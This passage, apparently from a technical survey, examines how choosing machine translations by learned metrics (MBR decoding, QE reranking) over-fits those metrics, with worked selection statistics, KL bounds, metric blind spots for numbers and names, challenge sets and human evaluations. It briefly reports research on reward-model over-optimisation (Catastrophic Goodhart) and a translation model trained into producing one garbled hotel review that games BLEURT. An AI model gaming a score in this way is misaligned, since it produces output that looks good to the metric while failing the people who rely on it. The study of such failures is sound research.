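
Here var is the variance, the square of the sd. The share s is the slope of a regression of quality on score. Because the error is independent of quality, the covariance of quality and score is var(q), and dividing it by the variance of the score gives s. The formula holds for every score, including the winning one. If s is 0.8, a winner that scores 10 points above the pool's average is about 8 points better than average, and the other 2 points are error.

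Smith and Winkler recommend a correction of this kind, which pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand and pulls noisier estimates further. Ben-Haim points out that somebody has to supply the distributions. For translations, that means knowing how large the metric's errors are at each temperature.

### A cool pool and a hot pool

Write c for the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, so that c is 1.03 for four candidates and 3.25 for 1,024. The winner's average score and quality are then

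score = m + c × √(var(q) + var(e))

quality = m + c × var(q) ÷ √(var(q) + var(e))

The next table applies these formulas to a pool sampled at a low temperature and one sampled at a high temperature. The first three rows are illustrative assumptions that nobody has measured for a real system. The high-temperature pool is worse on average and slightly more varied in quality, and the metric makes much larger errors on it.

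| | Cool pool | Hot pool |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality (assumed) | 0 | −1 |
| Sd of quality (assumed) | 1 | 1.2 |
| Sd of error (assumed) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Share of the winner's lead that is real | 80% | 39% |
| Best of 4: score | 1.15 | 0.98 |
| Best of 4: quality | 0.92 | −0.23 |
| Best of 1,024: score | 3.63 | 5.24 |
| Best of 1,024: quality | 2.91 | 1.44 |

With four candidates, the cool pool does better on both measures. From six candidates on, the hot pool has the higher score. At 1,024 its score is far ahead, but its winner is only about half as good as the cool pool's. Error makes up 3.80 points of the hot winner's score of 5.24, compared with 0.73 points of the cool winner's score.

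Drawing more candidates widens the cool winner's lead in quality over the hot winner, from 1.15 at four candidates to 1.47 at 1,024, because each increase of 1 in c adds 0.89 to the cool winner's quality and only 0.75 to the hot winner's. The same increase adds 1.12 to the cool winner's score and 1.92 to the hot winner's, so anyone who looks only at the metric will conclude that the advantage of the higher temperature grows with the number of candidates.

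The reversal depends on the third row of the table. Going from cool to hot triples the sd of error but makes the sd of quality only 1.2 times as large. A hot pool can be the right choice if temperature adds useful variety without adding error. Suppose the hot pool's average is still −1, but its quality has an sd of 1.5 and the sd of the metric's error stays at 0.5. With four candidates, the hot pool's winner still has lower quality than the cool pool's (0.46 against 0.92). With 1,024, it has a higher score (4.14 against 3.63) and higher quality (3.62 against 2.91). The hot pool produces the better translation from about 22 candidates, but its winning score isn't higher until about 40, so choosing by score wrongly favours the cool pool between those sizes.

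With the original quality sd of 1.2 and an error sd of 0.5, the hot pool would need several hundred thousand candidates to make up for its lower average and produce the better winner. If the error sd is above about 1.07, the hot pool's winner is worse at any pool size.

In Freitag and colleagues' BLEURT search, low temperatures scored better with few candidates and high temperatures scored better with many. The same pattern appears whether the high temperature produces better translations or worse ones, so the search was not evidence that it had improved them. Only the human ratings could distinguish the two cases.

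The ratings fit the harmful version, but they don't prove that BLEURT's errors grew with temperature. The errors could plausibly have grown, because text sampled at τ = 2 looks less like the WMT translations that learned metrics are trained on.

### When a few errors are very large

Normal distributions make very large errors extremely rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine what happens when such errors are less rare. They also treat a score, in their case one that developers use to train chatbots, as true value plus error. In one version of their model, selection keeps only the outputs that score above a threshold, and they study how average quality changes as the threshold rises.

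They prove that the answer depends on the tail of the error distribution. If the error is independent of quality and has a light tail, as a normal distribution does, average quality rises without limit, provided quality has no upper limit. If the error has a heavy tail, one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and quality has a much lighter tail, average quality ends up where it would have been with no selection. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

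If quality and error are both normally distributed, a very high score most likely comes from high quality combined with a large error, because two fairly rare events together are more likely than a single extremely rare one. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the most likely cause is one enormous error, and the candidate doesn't need to be any better than average.

As a rough illustration, suppose that one candidate in a thousand in the table's cool pool, whatever its quality, gets 10 extra points by mistake. With 100 candidates, the average quality of the winner is about 2.0, compared with 2.2 without the error. With 1,024 candidates, there is a 64% chance that the pool contains at least one such candidate, which then wins, and the average quality falls to about 1.2 instead of rising to 2.9. If a higher temperature made these candidates ten times as common, a pool of about 100 would have the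 same 64% chance of containing one.

It isn't known whether translation metrics have errors like this. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are networks that score chatbot replies as a human might. The scores from one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly normally distributed across 16,000 texts generated by a chatbot. The researchers also searched directly for high-scoring strings of tokens. The best one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary output, but its log-probability was about −1,340, so no realistic amount of sampling would produce it. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

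Light tails are also not enough if the size of the error depends on quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is common in practice. In their example, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The metric is exactly right about candidates with a quality below −1 or above 1, and its errors for the rest have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A score of 6 is therefore far more likely to come from a mediocre candidate with a lucky error than from a candidate whose quality is 6, so even very strict selection picks winners from the mediocre group. The paper gives 0 as the limit of their average quality as selection gets stricter, but it should be 1, the top of that group, because better candidates within it need slightly less luck. With 1,024 candidates, the winner's quality would average about 0.4, and that of the best candidate in the pool about 3.2.

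This seems closer to the situation in translation than a single enormous error does. A metric could be reliable on plain, accurate translations and erratic on unusual ones, which are more common at higher temperatures. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the same kind of dependence is why quality has fallen under strong optimisation in experiments with reward models, even though the tails look light.

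### How far selection can move from the sampler

Picking the best of N outputs changes how likely each output is to appear. The usual measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the sampler. It is the average, over the outputs that selection produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability with selection to its probability without it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

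For best-of-N selection, researchers had long used the formula

log N − (N − 1)/N

as if it were exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper limit. It comes to 0.64 nats for four candidates and 5.93 for 1,024. The limit grows slowly because an output can't win without being drawn, and N draws make it at most N times as likely to appear as one draw does. No single log-ratio can therefore exceed log N.

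The true divergence can be much smaller when the sampler often produces repeated outputs. If a sampler can produce only two outputs, with equal probability, selection can at most make the better one certain, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, even with a million draws. Beirami and colleagues also prove that the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. With N = 1,024, this guarantees a close match only if the most likely translation has a probability well below one in two million. In the 2023 experiment, a typical English–German winner at τ = 1 had a probability of about one in 49,000 under the model, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and the true divergence may have been well below 5.93. Raising the temperature makes repeated outputs less common, so selection can get closer to that limit.

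The divergence also limits how much selection can raise the average error. If the errors are normal, a divergence of d nats can raise their average by at most √(2d) standard deviations, whether or not the errors depend on quality. For d = 5.93, that is 3.4 standard deviations. In the two-pool example, the limit is therefore about 1.7 points of error for the cool pool and 5.2 for the hot one, although the limit on the divergence is 5.93 nats for both. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, however, the average score can be arbitrarily high even when the divergence is arbitrarily small, because making one enormous error slightly more common adds little to the divergence.

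The formula measures distance from the sampler, but a high temperature has already moved the sampler away from the original model. In the earlier four-word example ("house", "home", "building" and "mouse"), epsilon sampling at τ = 1 differs from the model by 0.01 nats, since it only removes "mouse". At τ = 2 the difference is 0.064 nats. Over 20 such steps, the difference adds up to 0.2 nats at τ = 1 and 1.3 nats at τ = 2, before any selection. Simply adding these figures to the 5.93 would be incorrect, because the winner is not a typical draw from the sampler, and selection may favour exactly the translations that the temperature made more likely. Two systems with the same N can therefore have the same limit under the formula but end up at very different distances from the model.

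### What averaging over pseudo-references removes

The distance formula assumes that each candidate has a fixed score, as in QE reranking. In MBR decoding, the score also depends on the pseudo-references, and a higher temperature changes these as well as the candidates.

It helps to divide the error in two. When the metric compares a candidate h with a pseudo-reference y,

u(h, y) = q(h) + b(h) + r(h, y)

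Here b(h) is the part of the error that is the same for a given candidate whichever pseudo-reference the metric uses, and r(h, y) is the part that varies with the pseudo-reference. If the r errors are independent, averaging over N pseudo-references divides their variance by N but doesn't change b.

If the hot pool's error sd of 1.5 applies to one comparison, and b and r each account for half of the variance, the sd of the average error is 1.09 with 16 pseudo-references and 1.06 with 1,024. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from the first 16 comparisons. If the cool pool's error divides in the same way, the winner among 1,024 candidates has a quality of 1.92 in the hot pool and 3.06 in the cool one, both higher than without averaging. But the hot winner still has the higher score, 4.20 against 3.45, so averaging reduces the reversal but doesn't remove it.

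The surviving error b has two sources, the metric itself and the translation model. If most samples render "mit Ansage" word for word as "with announcement", a candidate that does the same will agree with most of the pseudo-references, and drawing more samples from the same model won't help. A higher temperature might reduce the model's part of the error, because its most common mistake would appear in fewer samples. But it also makes the pseudo-references worse translations. Ohashi and colleagues found that one sampler gave the best candidates and another gave the best pseudo-references, which suggests that a single temperature may not suit both roles.

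In 2023, Freitag and colleagues graded the chosen translations against a human reference. Under the model, a candidate that won because its r errors happened to favor it would have lost that advantage in the grading, so noise from the pseudo-references can't explain why BLEURT scores were still higher at τ = 2 in three directions.

### The case for more varied pseudo-references

There is a theoretical argument that more varied samples are good for MBR. Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, treat each pseudo-reference as a judge that gives every candidate a score, and the MBR score as the judges' average. They then divide the squared difference between that average and the human score into two terms:

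error of the average = bias − diversity

Bias is the squared difference between a single judge's score and the human score, averaged over all judges and candidates. Diversity is the squared difference between a single judge's score and the judges' average score, averaged in the same way.

Diversity is subtracted from bias, so for a given bias, pseudo-references whose scores vary more leave a smaller error. Suppose humans would give a translation 0.70, and scoring it against two pseudo-references gives 0.60 and 0.90. The bias is (0.01 + 0.04)/2 = 0.025. The average score is 0.75, so the diversity is 0.0225 and the remaining error is 0.0025. One score is too low and the other too high, so their errors partly cancel. If the scores had been 0.80 and 0.90, the bias would still have been 0.025, but both scores would have been too high. The diversity would have been only 0.0025, leaving an error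 of 0.0225, nine times as large.

Adding variety doesn't always help, because the spread of the scores is part of both terms. If both pseudo-references had given 0.75, the diversity would have been zero and the bias 0.0025, for the same error as with 0.60 and 0.90. Kamigaito and colleagues call this a trade-off and prove one extreme case of it. As the bias approaches zero, so does the diversity, because scores that are all close to the correct value are also close to each other.

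They also break the two terms down further. The result is easiest to read as a formula for the error that remains after averaging over N pseudo-references:

(average error)² + variance/N + (1 − 1/N) × covariance

The variance measures how much one judge's errors differ between candidates, and the covariance measures how much two judges share errors on the same candidates. (The paper calculates both from the scores instead of the errors. This is exact only if all the candidates are equally good, because otherwise two judges who correctly agree on which translation is better would count as sharing an error.) The first term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the choice. The second shrinks as N grows. The third approaches the full covariance, which corresponds to b in the previous section. Varied pseudo-references help if they reduce the covariance, but they do little if they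 only increase the variance, because averaging removes that anyway.

To test the theory, Kamigaito and colleagues translated from English into German and Russian. They drew 64 candidates per sentence with epsilon sampling and kept these fixed. They then varied the pseudo-references, using five sampling methods and sets of 4 to 64. Pseudo-references from ancestral sampling had the highest bias but also the greatest diversity, and sometimes gave better results than the others. Across all the settings, greater diversity correlated with better COMET scores (rank correlations of 0.46 for German and 0.64 for Russian). COMET was also the utility metric, but the correlations were stronger when they scored the chosen translations with BLEURT (0.63 and 0.88).

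But the experiment couldn't detect the errors that matter most for over-fitting. Measuring the bias properly requires human scores for every candidate, and Kamigaito and colleagues replaced those with COMET's own score against a human reference. If COMET overrates a candidate by the same amount whether the reference is human or sampled, the two scores match and the measured bias is zero. They therefore measured the error that comes from using samples as references, but not the error that comes from the metric itself. Even that partial measure was a poor predictor of quality for Russian when translations were scored with BLEURT, since the correlation between lower total error and better translations fell from 0.60 to −0.06.

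The decomposition also covers only half of what temperature changes, since it doesn't explain the effect of diversity among the candidates, as Kamigaito and colleagues acknowledge. They address diversity with a separate argument from information theory, in which more varied samples can carry more information about which candidate a human would choose. But that argument bounds the error of the best possible selection method, and a particular metric may not be able to use the extra information. In the two-pool example, the hot pool varies more in quality, and a perfect metric would pick a winner worth 2.90 from its 1,024 candidates, while the flawed metric picks one worth 1.44.

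## Tests that look for errors the metrics miss

Evaluations of a metric usually report how well its scores agree with human ratings on average, which reveals little about the particular errors it misses. One way to find those errors is to use the metric for MBR decoding and read the translations it selects. If the metric penalises some error too little, it will select candidates with that error more often than a better metric would from the same pool.

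### Length bias

Müller and Sennrich (2021) tried this in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* with metrics that match words or characters. One was chrF, which combines precision (the share of the candidate that occurs in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference that occurs in the candidate). Users can set the weight of each.

Müller and Sennrich found that MBR has the same length bias as the metric it uses. From German to French, the human translations averaged 20.2 tokens and random samples from the model 20.0. MBR chose translations that averaged 18.0 tokens with chrF weighted towards precision, 20.9 with chrF weighted towards recall, and 19.6 with BLEU, which is based on precision. In all four language pairs for which they report lengths, MBR chose the shortest translations with the precision-weighted chrF, and the longest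 of any MBR setting with the recall-weighted one. They tried to remove the bias by scoring each pair of samples in both directions and combining the two scores, but the chosen translations were then too short with every metric they tested.

MBR was good at removing errors that made a candidate unlike the rest of the pool. In one experiment, about 10% of the training examples were source sentences copied without translation. Beam search then produced copies around half of the time, and MBR less than 10%. A wrong date also makes a candidate differ from the rest of the pool, but MBR can use that difference to reject the candidate only if it affects the metric's score.

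### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, applied the same test to COMET. They trained one model for each direction between German and English, on about 5.6 million sentence pairs, and drew 100 ancestral samples for each of about 1,000 test sentences per direction. They used the samples as both candidates and pseudo-references. They tested two versions of COMET separately as the utility metric: wmt20-comet-da, trained on general quality ratings, and wmt21-comet-mqm, trained on MQM scores. For comparison, they also used BLEU and chrF++, a variant of chrF that counts words as well as characters.

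Reading the winning translations revealed wrong numbers and names. One German sentence says that a musician, Green, left a band in 1970, three years after it was founded. With chrF++, MBR chose "Already three years after the foundation, Green left the band in 1970", which is clumsy but correct. With COMET, it chose "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980". In another sentence, the Algerian president Tebboune became "Tebboene". Most of the samples in such cases had the right number or name, so the pseudo-references contained the information needed to reject the error.

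To see how common this was, Amrhein and Sennrich used a script to compare the numbers in each translation with those in the source, and people's names with those in a human reference. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall; a perfect match would score 100.

| Output | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
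| Second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with wmt20-comet-da | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with wmt21-comet-mqm | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |

Even human translations score below 100, because the script counts harmless changes such as "15:00" for "3 pm" as errors. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore checked by hand every number the script flagged in the MBR output. About 3% of all numbers were false alarms, whichever metric was used to choose the translations. Genuine errors affected 4.4% of numbers with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with wmt20-comet-da and 16.6% with wmt21-comet-mqm.

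The samples were the same for all four metrics, so the difference between 4.4% and 16.6% comes from the metrics. The comparison with beam search doesn't isolate the effect of the metrics as well, because sampling without a cut-off probably produces more wrong numbers before any metric is applied, and even BLEU and chrF++ did worse than beam search. The evidence on names is also weaker, because wmt20-comet-da did about as well as BLEU in German–English.

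The version trained on MQM scores did worst, which is odd because MQM heavily penalises mistakes such as a wrong year. A follow-up experiment partly explains this. Amrhein and Sennrich chose from the samples again, but compared each candidate with two human references instead of the other samples. The number score of wmt21-comet-mqm rose from 82.4 to 91.4 in German–English and from 77.1 to 86.0 in English–German, so many of its errors came from using samples as references. The scores of wmt20-comet-da changed by half a point or less. With human references, both versions of COMET matched BLEU on numbers in German–English but were still 3 to 6 points behind it in English–German.

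### Changing one thing at a time

Amrhein and Sennrich then measured how heavily wmt20-comet-da penalises each kind of error. They took a human translation as the candidate and computed its average score against the 100 samples, as in MBR. Next they changed one thing in it, such as a digit, and scored the altered version against the same 100 samples. The drop in score was the penalty for that change. They did this for numbers, names and, for comparison, random nouns, and averaged the drops over the test sentences. Copies of the source and unrelated sentences served as controls.

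| Change to the candidate | Drop, German–English | Drop, English–German |
|---|---|---|
| One digit of a number substituted | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Whole number replaced | 0.064 | 0.040 |
| Whole name replaced | 0.122 | 0.103 |
| One letter of a noun substituted | 0.270 | 0.180 |
| Whole noun replaced | 0.320 | 0.347 |
| Untranslated copy of the source | 0.593 | 1.449 |
| Unrelated sentence | 1.277 | 1.560 |

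A misspelt noun therefore lowered the score at least four times as much as an entirely wrong number. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average in absolute terms, several times the penalty for a wrong digit. COMET does penalise wrong numbers, and in an earlier WMT test, where paired translations differed only by a swapped number, it mostly scored the correct one higher. But the candidates in a real pool differ in many ways at once, and a slightly better phrase can outweigh a wrong year, which explains how the candidate with 1980 could win.

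Poor pseudo-references could have hidden the errors, so Amrhein and Sennrich repeated the test with two human translations as the references and altered beam search output as the candidates. The average penalty for changing a number rose from 0.037 to 0.068. The penalty for changing a noun also rose, from 0.232 to 0.360, and was still about five times the penalty for changing a number.

BLEU penalised changes to numbers and names more than changes to nouns, even though it treats all words alike. Amrhein and Sennrich suggest this is because a noun often has several possible translations. If the original noun didn't occur in a sample, changing it loses no match. A number usually has only one correct form, so changing it loses a match in most comparisons.

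### Retraining on deliberate errors

Wrong numbers may be too rare in COMET's training data for it to learn how serious they are. To test this, Amrhein and Sennrich took system translations containing a number or a name from the original data and made changes like those in the table. They subtracted a fixed penalty from each altered translation's human rating, and retrained wmt20-comet-da on about 61,000 altered examples and the 640,000 original ones.

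The largest penalty tested (0.8 on a standardised rating scale) raised the average drop in score for a changed number from 0.037 to 0.393, which was more than the drop for a changed noun. Substituting a single digit still lowered the score less than substituting one letter of a noun.

The translations that MBR chose improved much less. F1 for numbers rose from 90.3 to 92.7 in German–English, against 95.9 for beam search, and from 89.1 to 90.2 in English–German, against 95.7. Retraining helped most with names in English–German, where F1 rose from 54.2 to 60.5. The penalty increased tenfold while F1 for numbers rose by only one or two points, perhaps partly because the sensitivity test used the same artificial changes as the retraining, while the errors in real samples are more varied and occur together with other differences.

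The improvement shrank once altered examples made up more than about a tenth of the data. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the pretrained language model inside COMET gives different numbers nearly identical representations, and does the same for different rare names, and that this would be hard to undo with later training.

Retraining raised the metric's average correlation with human rankings of whole systems by only 0.006. The usual way of evaluating a metric would therefore not have revealed either the weakness or the improvement.

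The study covered only COMET and one language pair, and it wasn't an exhaustive search for weaknesses. Amrhein and Sennrich also saw a few translations with reversed meanings and nonsensical German compounds, but didn't count them.

### Why sampled candidates are a harder test

Developers trained these metrics mostly on ratings of competition systems, which generally used beam search, and on comparisons with human references. Beam search rarely gets a year wrong, because the correct year usually has a high probability. A metric that ignores years can therefore rank beam search systems very well. Sampled translations contain more such errors, and in MBR the metric compares them with other samples, which may also contain errors.

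Over-fitting can occur even when an error has no effect on the metric's score. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 2% of candidates contain a wrong number at τ = 1 and 6% at τ = 2, and that wrong numbers neither affect the score nor correlate with anything that does. The highest-scoring candidate will then contain a wrong number at those same rates, whether the pool has four candidates or 1,024. The more varied pool at τ = 2 may also contain better wording, which the metric does reward, so the score can rise while the number of serious errors triples.

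This may have happened in the 2023 human evaluation, but there is no direct evidence, because Freitag and colleagues chose translations with BLEURT rather than COMET and didn't break the errors down by kind. Epsilon sampling should also exclude many wrong digits. Amrhein and Sennrich's samples had no cut-off, so their error rates are probably higher than epsilon sampling would produce with the same metrics.

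### A hotel review that matches every reference

Some text gets a high score whatever the metric compares it with. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, found examples by minimum risk training, which adjusts a translation model to raise the average metric score of its own candidate translations. They did this separately for several metrics, in both directions between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish.

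Optimising an English–German model for BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15%, but its BLEU score fell to zero and its COMET score became negative. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the model produced the same garbled German hotel review, which praises the location and the staff and includes the non-existent word "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly, "helphelpful"). For another 386 sentences, it produced the same review with one extra capital letter. The review's BLEURT score was 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

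If this review appeared among the candidates for a news sentence, MBR with BLEURT would probably select it, regardless of the number of pseudo-references. But the chance of sampling it from an ordinary translation model is negligible, even at τ = 2. Yan and colleagues found it only by training the model towards high scores, which is much stronger optimisation than choosing among 1,024 samples. The review is evidence that BLEURT can fail badly on unusual text, but not that the 2023 pools contained such text.

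When Yan and colleagues optimised translation into English for BLEURT, the other learned metrics generally improved as well. For translation out of English, those metrics fell, severely in English–German and English–Chinese. These were also the two directions in the 2023 evaluation where the MBR setting with the best BLEURT score had the worst human score. BLEURT may be easier to exploit in German and Chinese than in English, although a match in two directions could be a coincidence.

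The review probably came from the training data. The English–German corpus contains many hotel reviews with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable", so the translation model can easily produce them. Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT's training data, much of it artificial, had a similar imbalance. Optimising German–English translation for BARTScore, which scores a translation by the probability a language model assigns to it, instead led to outputs that repeated "Mallorca!" over and over.

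COMET did not collapse in this way. Optimising it for English–German raised its own score by 13% and BLEURT's by nearly 2%, while BLEU fell by 15%. When Yan and colleagues optimised BLEURT and COMET together, the repeated hotel reviews disappeared. But they point out that their method finds a flaw in one metric by comparing it with the others, so it can't find a flaw that all the metrics share.

### Challenge sets

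Researchers also write examples to expose weaknesses in metrics. The WMT evaluation task collects these "challenge sets" each year, runs the participating metrics on them, and returns the scores to the sets' creators for analysis. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* describes four sets from 2025, all of which exposed weaknesses in current metrics.

CoDrift consists of translations that begin correctly and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. QE metrics, including COMETKiwi and MetricX, often gave them high scores. This matters most for QE reranking, because in MBR the irrelevant part would usually match few of the pseudo-references.

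GAMBIT+ tests metrics for gender bias using pairs of translations that differ only in the gender of a person whose gender the source doesn't specify. A fair metric would score both versions the same, but every metric in the analysis showed a significant difference, from under 4% to over 100% on a normalised scale. Most metrics scored the masculine version higher, except for some jobs stereotypically associated with women, such as nursing. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate can make even a small bias much stronger, because when two candidates are otherwise identical, the version with the higher score is chosen every time.

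SSA-MTE covers 11 language pairs involving African languages. For most metrics, the correlation with human ratings was below 0.4, and for translation from Portuguese into Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, the correlations were around 0.1. chrF, a much simpler metric, did about as well as MetricX-25. The fourth set, MSLC25, includes empty, low-quality and wrong-language translations, and some metrics gave them unexpected scores.

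None of the four sets specifically tests numbers or names, so they don't show whether newer metrics still underpenalise a wrong year. General accuracy figures don't show this either. On individual translations in 2025, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human ordering of two translations 48.9% of the time on average. A baseline that receives only the translation, without the source or a reference, reached 49.4%, even though it can't tell whether 1980 should be 1970. The organisers note that the texts were unusually long and difficult that year, and language models did much better on individual translations in 2026. But a metric can have high average accuracy and still miss a particular kind of error if it is rare in the test data.

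Another WMT25 task tested this more directly by asking systems to mark the errors in a translation. The best system on average, GemSpanEval, found only 11% of the text that human annotators had marked as wrong, and 28% of what it marked was correct (with half credit if only the severity was wrong). AIP, which prompts language models, found 20% of the text the annotators had marked, but only 10% of what it marked was correct. Exact agreement is hard for people too. A second human annotator had an average F1 of 47, compared with 13 for GemSpanEval, but the annotator's F1 was only about 12 for English–Chinese and English–Japanese.

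The task included challenge sets again in 2026. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a copy of the conference programme, lists QEbreak, an audit of whether metrics treat omissions differently from additions, and a new benchmark for gender bias across occupations.

WMT (2026) also added a task in which systems decide whether a translation contains any errors. This is a stricter test for blind spots than a quality score, because a system that overlooks one wrong digit gets the answer wrong, however good the rest of the translation is. That year the organisers also switched to references that were either corrected machine translations or generated and selected automatically. Metrics that use these references are now tested in conditions closer to MBR decoding, where the references are also machine translations.

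## Human evaluations of metric-guided decoding

A metric with blind spots can still improve translations if choosing by its score removes more errors than it introduces. Early human evaluations mostly found an improvement, at least with MBR, but a larger evaluation in 2024, with a more fluent translation model, mostly found none.

### The early evaluations

Freitag and colleagues ran the first of these evaluations for *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*. They drew 1,000 ancestral samples per sentence from a model with 375 million parameters and applied MBR separately with five utility metrics: BLEU, chrF, YiSi (which matches words by comparing their BERT vectors) and two versions of BLEURT. Nine professional translators marked errors in the results. The table gives the MQM score first (lower is better) and then the score on the newer BLEURT (higher is better).

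| Output | English–German | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.03 / 71.6 | 0.35 / 75.2 |
| MBR with BLEU | 1.86 / 70.5 | 0.32 / 75.0 |
| MBR with chrF | 2.14 / 71.4 | 0.38 / 75.3 |
| MBR with YiSi | 2.45 / 71.6 | 0.31 / 75.1 |
| MBR with older BLEURT | 1.57 / 77.1 | 0.30 / 77.3 |
| MBR with newer BLEURT | 1.66 / 79.0 | 0.27 / 78.2 |
| Second human translation | 0.39 / 75.6 | 0.45 / 75.4 |

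In English–German, both versions of BLEURT significantly beat beam search, with error scores 23% and 18% lower. In German–English they also did better, but beam search made so few errors that the differences weren't significant.

The scores were inflated even where the translations had improved. In English–German, the newer BLEURT scored its own selections 3.4 points higher than the second human translation, whose error score was less than a quarter of theirs. It also scored them 1.9 points higher than the older version's selections, which had slightly fewer errors.

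The improvement depended on the quality of the pool. In a cheaper test, three professional translators rated English–German segments from 0 to 6. With the main model, MBR raised the average from 4.47 to 4.67. With a weaker model of 93 million parameters, it lowered the average from 4.31 to 3.55, although BLEURT rose by 0.8 points. Freitag and colleagues also tried taking the candidates from one model and the pseudo-references from the other. BLEURT was 76.2 when the weaker model supplied only the pseudo-references and 73.0 when it supplied only the candidates, so poor candidates seem to do more harm than poor pseudo-references. However, they had no human ratings for either combination.

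QE reranking did badly on the main model's samples. Raters gave 4.05 to the translations selected by the 2020 version of COMET-QE, a reference-free relative of COMET, and 3.44 to those selected by the 2021 version, both below beam search. Some of the selected translations were unrelated to the source. Comparing them with pseudo-references would probably have ruled these out.

In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022) tested whether reranking could do better. They used two strong models that had won their language pairs at WMT 2019 and two small ones trained on just over 200,000 examples each. They generated candidates with nucleus sampling for the strong models and beam search for the small ones, so the pools contained fewer very bad translations than pools of ancestral samples would.

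Annotators rated translations chosen by four methods on a scale from 1 to 5. The simplest method was reranking with COMET-QE alone. "Tuned" reranking used a weighted sum of four QE metrics and the translation model's log-probability, with weights set to maximise COMET on separate data. The third method was MBR with COMET, and the fourth used tuned reranking to shorten the list of candidates before MBR. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over beam search.

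| Output | English–German, strong | English–Russian, strong | English–German, small | English–French, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| COMET-QE reranking | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Tuned reranking | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90* | 4.05* |
| MBR with COMET | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79* | 4.05* |
| Tuned reranking, then MBR | 4.30 | 3.72* | 3.83* | 4.09* |
| Human translation | 4.51 | 4.07 | 4.38 | 4.00 |

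Reranking with COMET-QE alone never beat beam search in human evaluations, even though COMET and BLEURT scores rose in all four columns. A researcher who reranked translations with COMET-QE and checked the results with BLEURT, a metric from another developer, would still have reported an improvement.

The other methods clearly helped the small models but helped the strong ones much less. Fernandes and colleagues (2022) also had annotators mark individual errors in the strong models' output. In English–Russian, MBR reduced major and critical errors from 288 to 222, and the two-stage method reduced them to 179. In English–German, where beam search was already good, MBR with a single metric increased major errors from 139 to 161, while tuned reranking reduced them to 109.

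### A large test with Gemini

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, repeated the comparison with a large language model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. They drew 128 translations per sentence with epsilon sampling and chose among them with many metrics, using MBR for metrics that need a reference and QE reranking for the rest. The baseline was greedy decoding from the same model.

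The human evaluation covered 400 segments in each of six language pairs. The same rater judged every translation of a given segment, so a strict or lenient rater affected all the methods equally. But each translation had only one rater, so that person's oversights and tastes were not averaged out.

In human evaluations, translations chosen with a single metric generally did not beat greedy decoding, and with some metrics they were significantly worse. Yet they scored higher than greedy decoding on metrics related to the one used to choose them.

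Kovacs and colleagues call this metric bias. They scored the output of each decoding method with every metric. Each metric gave its highest score to the translations it was used to select, and metrics from the same family (those with a similar design and training data) also inflated their scores.

The evidence of bias in the selecting metric is that human raters found no improvement to match its high scores. The high scores alone do not demonstrate bias, because QE reranking picks the highest-scoring candidate in the pool. Even with a perfect metric, the translations it was used to select would score higher than those selected by other methods.

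*Adding Chocolate to Mint* reports a similar pattern for Tower-v2, a language model trained for translation, with 20 candidates per sentence. The English–Chinese results below are for the 7-billion-parameter version. A lower MetricX score is better.

| Decoding | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi | MetricX | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.2 | 72.9 | 81.2 | 1.40 | 43.2 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 | 1.30 | 39.8 |
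| MBR with BLEURT | 87.1 | 74.3 | 81.7 | 1.29 | 38.9 |

Translations selected with COMET scored slightly below greedy decoding on BLEURT, and those selected with BLEURT scored slightly below it on COMET. Both sets scored above greedy decoding on COMETKiwi and MetricX, and in the other three translation directions both kinds of MBR improved scores on all the neural metrics. These gains may not be independent confirmation, because metrics trained on similar data can share errors.

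The inflation also appeared in individual sentences. For sentences where MBR with COMET left chrF unchanged, the COMET score still rose by almost 2 points on average. The study found a similar distortion when it compared COMET with human scores on WMT 2024 data.

Over-fitting also occurred when the metric was a language model. When the judge Prometheus 2 chose Chinese–English translations, its average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

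### From "not yet shipped" to "out of stock"

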